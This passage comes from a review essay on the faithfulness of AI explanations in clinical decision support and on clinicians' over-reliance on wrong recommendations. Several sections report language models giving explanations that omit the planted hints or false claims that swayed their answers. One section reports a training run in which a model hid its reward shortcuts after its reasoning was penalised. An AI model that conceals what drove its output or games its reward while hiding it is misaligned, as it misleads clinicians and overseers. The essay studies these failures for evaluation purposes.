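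One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused treatment. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other fact in the case, with an effect of 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

Demographic facts such as age had little effect on the two GPT models' answers to these exam questions, and the models' explanations rarely cited these facts. The invented falls-clinic model is therefore worse on this point than the models in the study. But age has more room to influence a referral, because referrals depend more on judgement than exam questions, which usually have one right answer.

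### Deleting the reasons

Later studies started from the reasons the model gave. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions. When they blacked out the words a reasoning step quoted, the answer changed for about 10% of steps.

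As in other deletion tests, overlapping clues can hide one another's influence, so these figures probably understate how faithful the explanations are. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting single steps gives only a lower bound. The problem would be at least as serious with geriatric records.

Bolla and colleagues found that deleting a cited concept changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of incorrect ones, which by their measure makes the wrong answers more faithful. They call this a paradox, but redundancy may also explain it. Models tend to be right about easy cases, where several clues point the same way, and their wrong answers may be less stable. Bolla and colleagues also had a language model reword the questions without changing the clinical details. For three of the six models, rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a cited concept did, so some of the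 changes after a deletion are probably noise.

In Afolabi and colleagues' study, deletions lowered the overall accuracy of all three models by one to five percentage points. The paper reports that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but that is misleading because it compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of right answers that deletions made wrong. ChatGPT got only eight questions wrong before the deletions, so even a few corrections would be a large share of them.

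*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more favourable evidence. It used a version of forward simulation in which other language models, instead of people, predicted a model's answers from its explanations, and the explanations helped them do so. About 7% of the leading models' explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models. An explanation can leave out some influences and still help predict what the model will do.

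### Planting a hint

Another test adds something that should not influence the answer. Afolabi and colleagues appended a hint for a wrong option to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". Claude chose the wrong option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did and gave medical reasons instead.

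Few clinicians would type such a hint, but patient records contain many misleading statements. For example, a doctor might mistake an older patient's delirium for dementia, and colleagues might copy the diagnosis from note to note until it looks established. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, studied this kind of influence by adding one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions. The sentence was either an invented clinical claim supporting a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct.

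The bare assertion led to more wrong choices than the invented claim. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the assertion and 21% after the invented claim. When the assertion appeared to come from an authority, it raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with 4 when it appeared to come from the patient. A mistake in a consultant's letter could therefore influence a model far more than the same mistake from the patient.

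Many language models write out their working in a reasoning trace before they write the response that the user reads. On a subset of 1,153 questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the trace and the response each mentioned the false sentence. For gpt-oss-120b, a model with a visible trace, the trace left it out in 2–6% of cases. The response left out 54% of the invented claims and 93% of the assertions.

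A response that doesn't mention the false sentence is not always unfaithful, because the model may have ignored that sentence. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option in only 2% of cases where its response didn't mention the invented claim, but in 61% of cases where it didn't mention the assertion.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also asked another language model to identify the answers that the false sentence had corrupted. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of them when reading an open model's trace, but never more than 32% when reading a response, while wrongly flagging about 5% of sound answers. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace, so a clinician usually sees only the response, which is less informative.

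Even a reasoning trace can leave out something that influenced the answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which a small model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning a false sentence added to the question. They added the beginning of each trace to the original question, which lacked the false sentence, and let the model finish. When the false sentence was an invented claim, the first third of the trace was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not, so the claim had already shaped the reasoning by that point.

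### Training reasons to look good

A developer might try to solve this by rewarding models for better reasons, but this can go wrong, as Google found. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes the company's safety work on one of its models, analyzes a small training run that was not part of any product. The run penalized shortcuts, which are ways to earn the training reward without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

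According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, so the penalty is the likely cause.

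A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them, and training rewards both equally. Most of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end of Google's run, so the text still had some use, but it was a worse guide than before to what the model was doing.

The same could happen with referrals. Suppose a developer trains a model on geriatricians' ratings of its reasons, and the geriatricians give low marks to "she is 84, so a falls clinic is unlikely to help". The model might stop using age or only stop mentioning it, and its ratings would improve either way. If it still used age, clinicians would no longer see the sentence that could have alerted them to this. Google's run didn't involve clinical advice, so this is an extrapolation, but the incentive is the same.

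### Errors in narrating another model

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by using a conventional program to make the recommendation and a language model only to describe it. Anyone can then check the description against the program's output.

The invented falls-clinic program gives a score of 0.8 to a patient who walks slowly and takes eight medicines but has never fallen. With the same background patients as before, her Shapley values are +0.30 for gait, +0.12 for medicines and −0.03 for falls. A language model might write, "The program suggests a falls clinic because of her slow gait, her fall history and her poor eyesight." Having no previous falls lowered her score slightly, and the program has no data on eyesight. A clinician would probably still believe both reasons, since previous falls and poor eyesight are real risk factors.

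*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes an automatic check in which a language model extracts each input's rank, direction and value from the narration. Software compares these with the original SHAP table, and a further step sends corrections to the model that wrote the narration. For clinical use, the check should also reject any reason that is missing from the table, such as eyesight in this example.

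*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined such errors in narrations about credit and employment decisions. The language models nearly always copied the predicted probability correctly. In 86% of the cases where they got an input's direction wrong, they presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Some of these errors occurred because the input sounded bad. In the credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but the language models sometimes described it as a problem. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the decision, they invented a reason.

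Data on older patients could cause the same problem. If a program had learned that patients with a walking frame fall less often than similar patients without one, a language model explaining the program's output might still list the frame as a risk factor for falls.

A correct narration also repeats any errors in the SHAP values, and it may make them seem more certain. When the calculation is short, a fixed template is safer. Software can fill in a sentence such as "Slow gait added 0.5 points" directly from the program's weights, and it cannot add a reason.

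### Citations as justification

Some systems search a collection of guidelines and pass the relevant passages to a language model, which cites them in its answer. The cited guideline may not exist, may not support the recommendation, or may not have influenced the answer. A reader can discover the first two problems by looking up the guideline, but discovering the third requires an experiment.

Suppose a patient has taken diazepam for five weeks. The model recommends withdrawing it and cites STOPP's four-week criterion for benzodiazepines. The citation is real and relevant, but the same advice probably appeared many times in the model's training text, and the model might recommend withdrawal without the guideline. A tester can check by changing "four weeks" to "eight weeks" in a copy of the guideline and asking again. If the model still recommends withdrawal and cites the altered criterion,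 its recommendation did not depend on the time limit it cited.

This does no harm while the guideline and the training text agree. It becomes dangerous when a hospital updates its guidance, because the model could keep giving the old advice while citing the new document. The model could also rely too much on a retrieved passage. Linzmayer and Elhadad's invented claims changed many answers, so a wrong or outdated passage could do the same.

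### What a clinician can check

The best argument for written reasons is that a clinician can use them without believing they describe the model's process. If the model writes that a patient has taken diazepam for longer than STOPP advises, the clinician can check the dates and the guideline, just as with a rule-based program. If the stated reason is correct and no exception applies, the recommendation has good support, however the model arrived at it.

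This makes Hatherley and colleagues' argument about justification more convincing for written reasons than for feature attributions, because a written reason can be a statement about the patient and the evidence. Checking a written reason against the record and the guideline is better than asking a second model. In Bolla and colleagues' study, pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, so agreement on the answer was little evidence for either model's reasons.

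The check covers only what the model has written. If the model left out a second guideline that recommends the opposite, the check won't reveal it unless the clinician already knows about that guideline. Nor would it reveal the influence of age in the falls-clinic example. The clinician could confirm that her 84-year-old patient walks slowly and fell in March, and the referral would be reasonable. Someone has to run the changed-fact test to discover that the model often doesn't recommend the same referral for a 64-year-old.

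## What have studies with care professionals tested?

De Lima and colleagues tested whether people could use Polygrid's diagram to work out the program's answer. The participants were mostly students, not care professionals, and they classified flowers instead of choosing referrals. But unlike the studies with professionals, this study compared people's answers with the model's output.

### Reading Polygrid's diagram

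The researchers emailed students at three Brazilian universities, and 56 people, with an average age of 24, completed the study. In each task, participants saw the measurements of one iris flower drawn as a polygon, next to the diagram's discs for three species, and had to say which species it was. This was a form of forward simulation, so the researchers removed the numbers that would have given away the model's answer. Participants also couldn't see the weights, which a clinician using the full diagram could inspect.

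The researchers excluded the ten people who got at least one of the easy practice tasks wrong. The other 46 gave the same answer as the model 92.7% of the time, whereas guessing would have matched it about a third of the time. This result probably overstates how readable the diagram is, because it leaves out the people who struggled most. Six of the ten had used a mobile device despite advice not to, so small screens may have caused some of their mistakes.

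Everyone also did the same kind of task with bar charts in place of the radar charts.

| | Radar charts | Bar charts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Average time per task | 11.5 seconds | 18.8 seconds |
| Agreement between participants (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.906 | 0.878 |

Accuracy differed by about two answers out of 276, which is inconclusive. People were clearly faster with the radar charts. They also made different mistakes with each chart type. All eight people who saw one flower as bars classified it correctly, but only four did with the radar chart. For another flower, all nine were right with the radar chart, but only five were right with the bars.

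These results don't show that participants followed Polygrid's calculation. An instruction video told them to compare the shapes of the polygons and to use the coloured weights only to break ties, whereas Polygrid compares weighted areas. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider it irrelevant, because participants' answers matched the true species about as often (93.8%) as they matched the model's.

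That comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Someone who follows a model's calculation should reproduce its mistakes, but the model was nearly always right on these flowers, so a person who recognised the species would have scored almost as well as one who understood the model. Only the flowers that the model got wrong could distinguish between these two people, and the study doesn't report results for those flowers separately.

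More revealing cases would be easy to find, for example by halving every measurement. A version of Polygrid without constants or inner rings would give the same answer, but many people would match the smaller polygon to a different species because its size would be closer to that species' outline. Participants who still predicted the model's answer would probably be using the weights.

Choosing referrals also differs from naming a flower's species. Each flower belongs to exactly one species, so a participant only has to find the best match, whereas a patient may need several referrals or none. For referrals, Polygrid compares each weighted area with a threshold, and a clinician can't tell from the shapes alone whether a fairly good match reaches it.

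De Lima and colleagues considered using data from the São Paulo home-care patients and recruiting specialists in the care of older people, but decided against it partly because the referrals in the data seemed inconsistent. Some patients with serious oral-health problems were not referred to the oral health team, while others with few problems were. A model trained on such data might make recommendations that a geriatrician would struggle to predict, even with a good diagram. They list a study with care professionals and real referrals as future work.

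### Four months in a nursing home

A mobile app for nursing-home staff recommends which resident's call to answer first and explains the recommendation with information about the call's priority and the resident. The developers worked on the design with 12 residents and 4 healthcare professionals, then evaluated the app with 12 people after four months of use. They concluded that it supported more accurate and efficient decisions. They also reported that being able to give feedback and add notes increased staff's confidence in the system.

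The evaluation included 12 people, which was enough to find usability problems but too few to measure the effect of the explanations. The developers attributed the greater confidence to feedback and notes, which staff could have had without explanations.

Confidence could also grow if the explanations were unfaithful. Suppose the app puts a resident's call first and gives her recent fall as the reason, when the calculation depended on how long she had been waiting. A nurse finds her trying to get out of bed alone and concludes that the app was right. The nurse will report that the recommendation was good, and nobody will discover that the reason was wrong. Over long use, staff learn much more about whether recommendations are useful than about how the program arrived at them.

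### SURGE-Ahead's discharge recommendations

The discharge system from Ulm is part of SURGE-Ahead, a German project for older surgical patients on wards without a geriatrician. According to the project's protocol, *Supporting SURgery with GEriatric Co-Management and AI (SURGE-Ahead)*, staff will see a dashboard with advice on geriatric care and a proposal for where the patient should go next.

For the project, Uihlein, Beissel and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations and Requirements of Surgical Staff*, asked 15 hospital doctors, nurses, physiotherapists and social workers what they wanted from the planned system, in interviews of about 14 minutes each. Their most common technical wish was for intuitive software, followed by easy access on mobile devices. On ethics, they most often expressed doubts about trusting such a system. They also wanted it to respect the patient's wishes and to leave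 responsibility with people. The interviews took place in April 2022, before there was a system to try, so they can't show how staff would respond to an actual explanation.

The project's latest results come from Kocar and colleagues, who chose their model so that clinicians could trace it. It consists of yes-or-no rules, such as whether, three days after surgery, a patient scores 50 or less on the Barthel Index, a measure of independence in everyday activities. The model compares the four possible destinations in pairs. Each of the six pairs has its own set of rules, and each rule counts towards one of the two destinations. Two more complex models, one of them a random forest, performed no better.

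This is a good basis for faithful explanations, but the complete calculation may still be long. The researchers considered up to 20 rules per pair, so a model could have as many as 120, plus a further step that turns the results into probabilities. They also produced a much shorter scorecard, in which four or more points suggest an acute geriatric unit:

| Patient characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
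| Barthel Index of 50 or less three days after surgery | 3 |
| Barthel Index of 65 or less at admission | 1 |
| Clinical Frailty Scale of 5 or more | 1 |
| Eight or more medicines | 1 |
| Aged 88 or over | 1 |

A clinician can use this card in seconds, and as a separate tool it would fully explain its own result. It would only partly explain the full model, because it leaves out the Barthel Index on the day after surgery, one of the model's three most influential inputs. Two patients who differ only in that score would get the same points, though the model might recommend different destinations for them. Kocar and colleagues tested how well the card identifies patients for the geriatric unit, using the same patients they had used to create it, but this test didn't measure how often the card agrees with the model.

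The model also never ranked rehabilitation first, although the geriatricians recommended it for nine patients. For three of them, the geriatricians' only reason was that a bed was available. The model had no data on beds, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of its advice couldn't have mentioned that reason.

The 82% agreement with geriatricians comes from stored data, and no clinician used the recommendations or explanations. Kocar and colleagues also report 85% for a "human-in-the-loop" approach, again without human participants. This figure is the model's accuracy after they removed the 15% of patients about whom the model was least certain, on the assumption that a geriatrician would review them.

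Agreement with geriatricians probably affects how patients fare. In the project's earlier study, patients whose discharge destination differed from the geriatricians' advice lost more function and more often returned to hospital within three months. But patients who are harder to place may also be sicker, which could explain some of these differences. Kocar and colleagues argue that a model that doctors can audit may foster trust and help them find mistakes. They haven't tested this yet, though a trial of the system is under way.

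### Which explanations do professionals ask for?

Nursing staff in Germany have compared different kinds of explanation, although not in a controlled experiment. *ExpliCareNEXT* (Hermann, van Ledden and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to recommend and prioritise tasks in nursing care. The researchers interviewed and observed staff in care institutions and held design workshops with them. They had planned to use LIME and SHAP, but early feedback suggested that their feature attributions alone wouldn't meet caregivers' needs. Caregivers wanted rule-based explanations that referred to the situation, so the developers added Anchors, a post hoc method that produces such rules.

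In the invented falls-clinic program, SHAP gives slow gait the most credit for a patient with all three risk factors, followed by the medicines and the previous fall. An anchor for the same patient might be "if a patient walks slowly and takes five or more medicines, the program suggests the clinic". Both explanations are correct, but the SHAP values compare her with the average patient, while the anchor gives facts that are enough for a referral. The anchor is more useful to a nurse who wants to know what the program will do with the next patient.

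The staff's preference therefore concerns more than presentation, but it doesn't show that the rules are more faithful. An anchor for a black-box model usually holds for most similar patients, but not all. Hermann and colleagues found that caregivers expected fixed, scenario-based reasoning but often received probabilistic explanations. A rule stated without its exceptions would match those expectations better, but could make the model seem more predictable than it is.

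Language was a bigger obstacle than the project team had expected, since many care homes rely on staff from abroad. Hermann and colleagues warn that people who aren't fluent in the system's language may follow or reject its advice without judging it critically. A translated explanation should ideally go through the same tests as the original, because a mistranslation can make a faithful explanation false.

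Clinicians interviewed in the Netherlands also cared more about when and how to use AI systems than about their technical details. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians wanted to know when a system was relevant, how it fitted into their work and what to do with its output. The experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The interviews covered clinical decision support in general, not the care of older people.

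Faithful explanations may still be worth the effort, because practical guidance also has to be true of the model. For example, a surgeon would find it useful to know that SURGE-Ahead's model never ranked rehabilitation first and that she should decide about it separately. She can use this advice without any mathematics, but someone had to examine the model's output to write it.

Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians experiment with AI systems to develop practical expertise. If this includes changing an input to see whether the recommendation changes, they are doing an informal version of the deletion test. They can learn something true about the program this way, even when its printed explanation is poor. But a busy clinician will try only a few changes, probably to inputs she already suspects matter.

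The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and reported having little legal or organisational support when a system was uncertain or wrong. With so little support, a better explanation may help clinicians notice an error without making it easier for them to act on it. The study included eight clinicians, which is enough to describe such concerns in depth but too few to estimate how common they are.

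### The Kenyan primary-care trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial that measured patient outcomes at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. This tool used GPT-4o, a language model, to check what the officer entered in the patient's record, then gave written advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

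The trial didn't test explanations, because all the officers with the tool received the same type of advice and the other officers had the tool switched off. Researchers asked some patients about the "clarity of explanations", but this meant what the officer had told them during the consultation, and the patients never saw the tool. The trial also provides little evidence about older people, since only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main analysis were over 55.

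The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups weren't spread evenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the other group.

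The trial found no clear benefit, but it didn't rule out a small one. The results are compatible with a range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The officers' notes did improve. When officers had the tool, the odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote and not in the care they gave. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, though few patients had a fever high enough to be included in the prescribing analysis.

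A panel of family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Since most of the advice was sound and officers seldom followed all of it, under-reliance was probably a bigger problem here than over-reliance.

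Better explanations might have persuaded more officers to act on the alerts. But officers might also have ignored alerts because they were short of time or knew something about the patient that wasn't in the record. To test whether better explanations would help, researchers would have to vary the explanation while keeping the advice the same.

### Comparing the outcomes

Studies in the Nairobi clinics have measured different outcomes for nearly the same tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports on an earlier version in the same network, in a study of about 40,000 visits. All the clinicians surveyed said the tool improved the care they gave, and those who had it made fewer errors. In the later trial, reviewers preferred the notes of officers with the tool, but patients were equally satisfied with or without it, and treatment failures didn't clearly fall. Measuring only clinicians'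 opinions would have missed these weaker results for patients.

Each outcome can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with a faithful explanation:

| Outcome | Where researchers measured it | What else could improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Nairobi clinicians and patients | Convenient software, or reasons that sound right |
| Stated trust | Nursing-home staff | Recommendations that usually turn out well |
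| Prediction of the model's output | Students using Polygrid | Knowing the right answer already |
| Decision quality | Reviews of notes and prescriptions in Nairobi | Good advice that clinicians follow without reading the reasons |
| Patient outcomes | Treatment failures in Nairobi | Better decisions, whatever led to them |

Asking care professionals to predict the model's output is the test most closely related to faithfulness, and it is a much better test when the model gets some of the cases wrong. It still can't replace comparing the explanation with the model itself.

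Patient outcomes matter most, but they are the hardest to use for comparing explanations. The Kenyan trial needed about 9,000 patients to have a good chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths. Changing only the explanation would probably have a smaller effect than adding the whole tool, so a trial of explanations might have to be even larger.

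Decision quality is a more realistic target. Researchers could give two groups of clinicians the same patients and the same recommendations, with a faithful explanation for one group and a merely plausible one for the other. They could compare both groups' decisions with the advice of experienced geriatricians, which SURGE-Ahead has already collected for its patients. Some of the recommendations would have to be wrong, because otherwise a clinician could score perfectly by accepting every one, regardless of the explanations.

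## Do explanations lead clinicians to follow wrong recommendations?

Clinicians often follow wrong recommendations, with or without an explanation. Explanations clearly made this worse in one experiment with medical students, but made no clear difference in two experiments with practising clinicians. In another experiment, radiologists did better with step-by-step reasons than without. None of these experiments tested a recommender system for geriatric care.

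### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting one that is right.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate |

A study that reports only how often clinicians agree with a program can't distinguish the two cells in the middle column. Suppose a program advises on whether to refer each of 100 patients to a falls clinic and is right about 80 of them. Its developer then adds explanations, with these invented results:

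| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 60 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Overall agreement | 68% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

The developer could truthfully report that clinicians' agreement with the recommendations rose by 12 percentage points. But clinicians make no more correct decisions than before, and they now follow 70% of the wrong recommendations instead of 40%. Patients could be worse off, because following a wrong recommendation can do more harm than rejecting a correct one. For example, stopping a drug that controls a patient's epilepsy is usually worse than continuing an unnecessary sedative for another month.

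More agreement can also improve decisions if the program is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a general experiment on AI advice that was right 75% of the time, participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They made the appropriate choice in 64% of trials, less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice. Explanations combined with more detailed advice raised the share of appropriate choices from 61.8% to 66.9% because participants followed the advice more often. They became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

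### Choosing antidepressants

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation and twelve with one, and a third of the recommendations were wrong. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, and a clinician scored 1 for choosing a drug the experts considered among the best, 0.5 for a fair choice and 0 for a poor one.

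One version of the recommendations gave no reason. A second gave only a placebo explanation, that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third listed four facts from the patient's history, much as a feature attribution would, and a fourth gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, right advice | Average score, wrong advice |
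|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without a recommendation, and wrong recommendations lowered this to 0.299 on average. They scored lowest when the wrong recommendation came with the four facts, the only explanation type for which Jacobs and colleagues reported a significant drop from 0.357.

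That comparison combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the explanation. The explanation's effect is the difference between the scores of 0.262 and 0.298, and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice does harm, but weak evidence that listing the patient's facts adds to that harm.

Failing to follow right advice lowered these clinicians' scores more than following wrong advice did. The right advice always named one of the best drugs, so a clinician who accepted it every time would have scored 1. Clinicians averaged 0.384 with right advice, which was not significantly better than with no advice. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

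Jacobs and colleagues made up both the recommendations and the explanations, without using a model. The explanations therefore could not be faithful or unfaithful, and the experiment tested only how clinicians respond to different kinds of explanation.

### Deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They first judged two cases without a model, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also received heatmaps, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the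 model had supposedly used.

Working alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the models changed this, in percentage points.

| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models still did harm when heatmaps were shown. The heatmaps seemed to reduce that harm by about 2 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit.

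This is surprising, because some of the heatmaps exposed the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, describes one model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A clinician could have worked out that the model was using the patient's bones as a sign of her age, but only by interpreting a coloured patch on an X-ray. The sentence "the model predicts pneumonia because she is over 80" might have alerted more clinicians, though the experiment didn't test this.

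### When patients' recoveries contradict the software

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians who follow wrong advice still learn from the results. Its two experiments included 105 and 118 physicians from an online survey platform. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with the same rare disease. Labels, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

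The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
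| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians who followed the AI's labels made the labels look accurate. In the first experiment, the average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. About 19 patients in the first group would recover, compared with 14 in the second, only because more of them had received an effective drug. A physician who compared the two groups without allowing for the difference in treatment would conclude that the AI was right.

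This can't explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. The physicians saw many recoveries after treatment and seem to have credited the drug, a mistake that Vinas and colleagues call a causal illusion. They had the information to avoid it. On average, they treated 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and about 70% recovered whether treated or not. The physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47.

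Sixty patients is a small sample for detecting a false label. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the difference between their recovery rates is uncertain by almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Vinas and colleagues didn't say whether anyone had validated the AI. A physician who assumed someone had could reasonably have kept some faith in its labels, but the belief that a useless drug worked fairly well is harder to defend.

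The patients had no medical history or other conditions. The study shows that physicians can keep trusting a wrong classification despite contrary evidence, but because the software gave no reasons for its labels, the study doesn't show whether an explanation would strengthen or weaken that trust.

### Can explanations help?

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of both benefit and harm. In the study, 257 Chinese medical students each answered 15 prescribing questions before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. About half also saw the model's written reasons. For each answer, students divided 100 percentage points among five medicines according to how likely they thought each was to be right, and their accuracy was the share they gave to the right medicine.

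Written reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was a small benefit:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points

That average counts all mistakes equally. The benefit would disappear if each point lost to wrong advice did about three and a half times as much harm as each point gained from right advice did good.

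Three experiments varied both the advice and the explanation, and their results on the effect of explanations conflict. The table gives the effects on accuracy in points out of 100, although each experiment measured accuracy differently.

| Experiment | Effect of explanation on right advice | Effect of explanation on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, four facts | +0.3 | −3.6 |
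| Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Khanna and colleagues, written reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Only the effects on the students are clearly larger than chance. This may be because a language model's paragraph is more persuasive than a heatmap or a list of facts, or because students know less than practising clinicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that supports the second possibility. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its answers in plain language. Persuasive explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

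However, in an exploratory analysis of Khanna and colleagues' experiment, reasons did slightly more harm than good overall even for the more competent students who were suitably unsure of their answers. These students gained 3.6 points from reasons when the advice was right and lost 12.4 points when it was wrong.

Explanations helped radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either with no help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the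 plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to catch errors. Their data support this only in comparison with a list of diagnoses. When the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% of the plain ones and 80.0% of those at the top of a list. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), which accounts for some of the gain. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, they found no significant advantage for step-by-step reasoning. At most, the study shows that this reasoning didn't increase over-reliance.

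The result for lists is worrying because many recommender systems produce ranked lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so readers stop looking for a sixth. A clinician who sees five suggested referrals may not think of one that the program left out.

Some experiments can't reveal over-reliance because participants see only correct advice. This was true of *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, which found that explanations improved accuracy. In other experiments, explanations added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when explanations were added, but the second increase wasn't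 statistically significant.

### When rejecting right advice costs more

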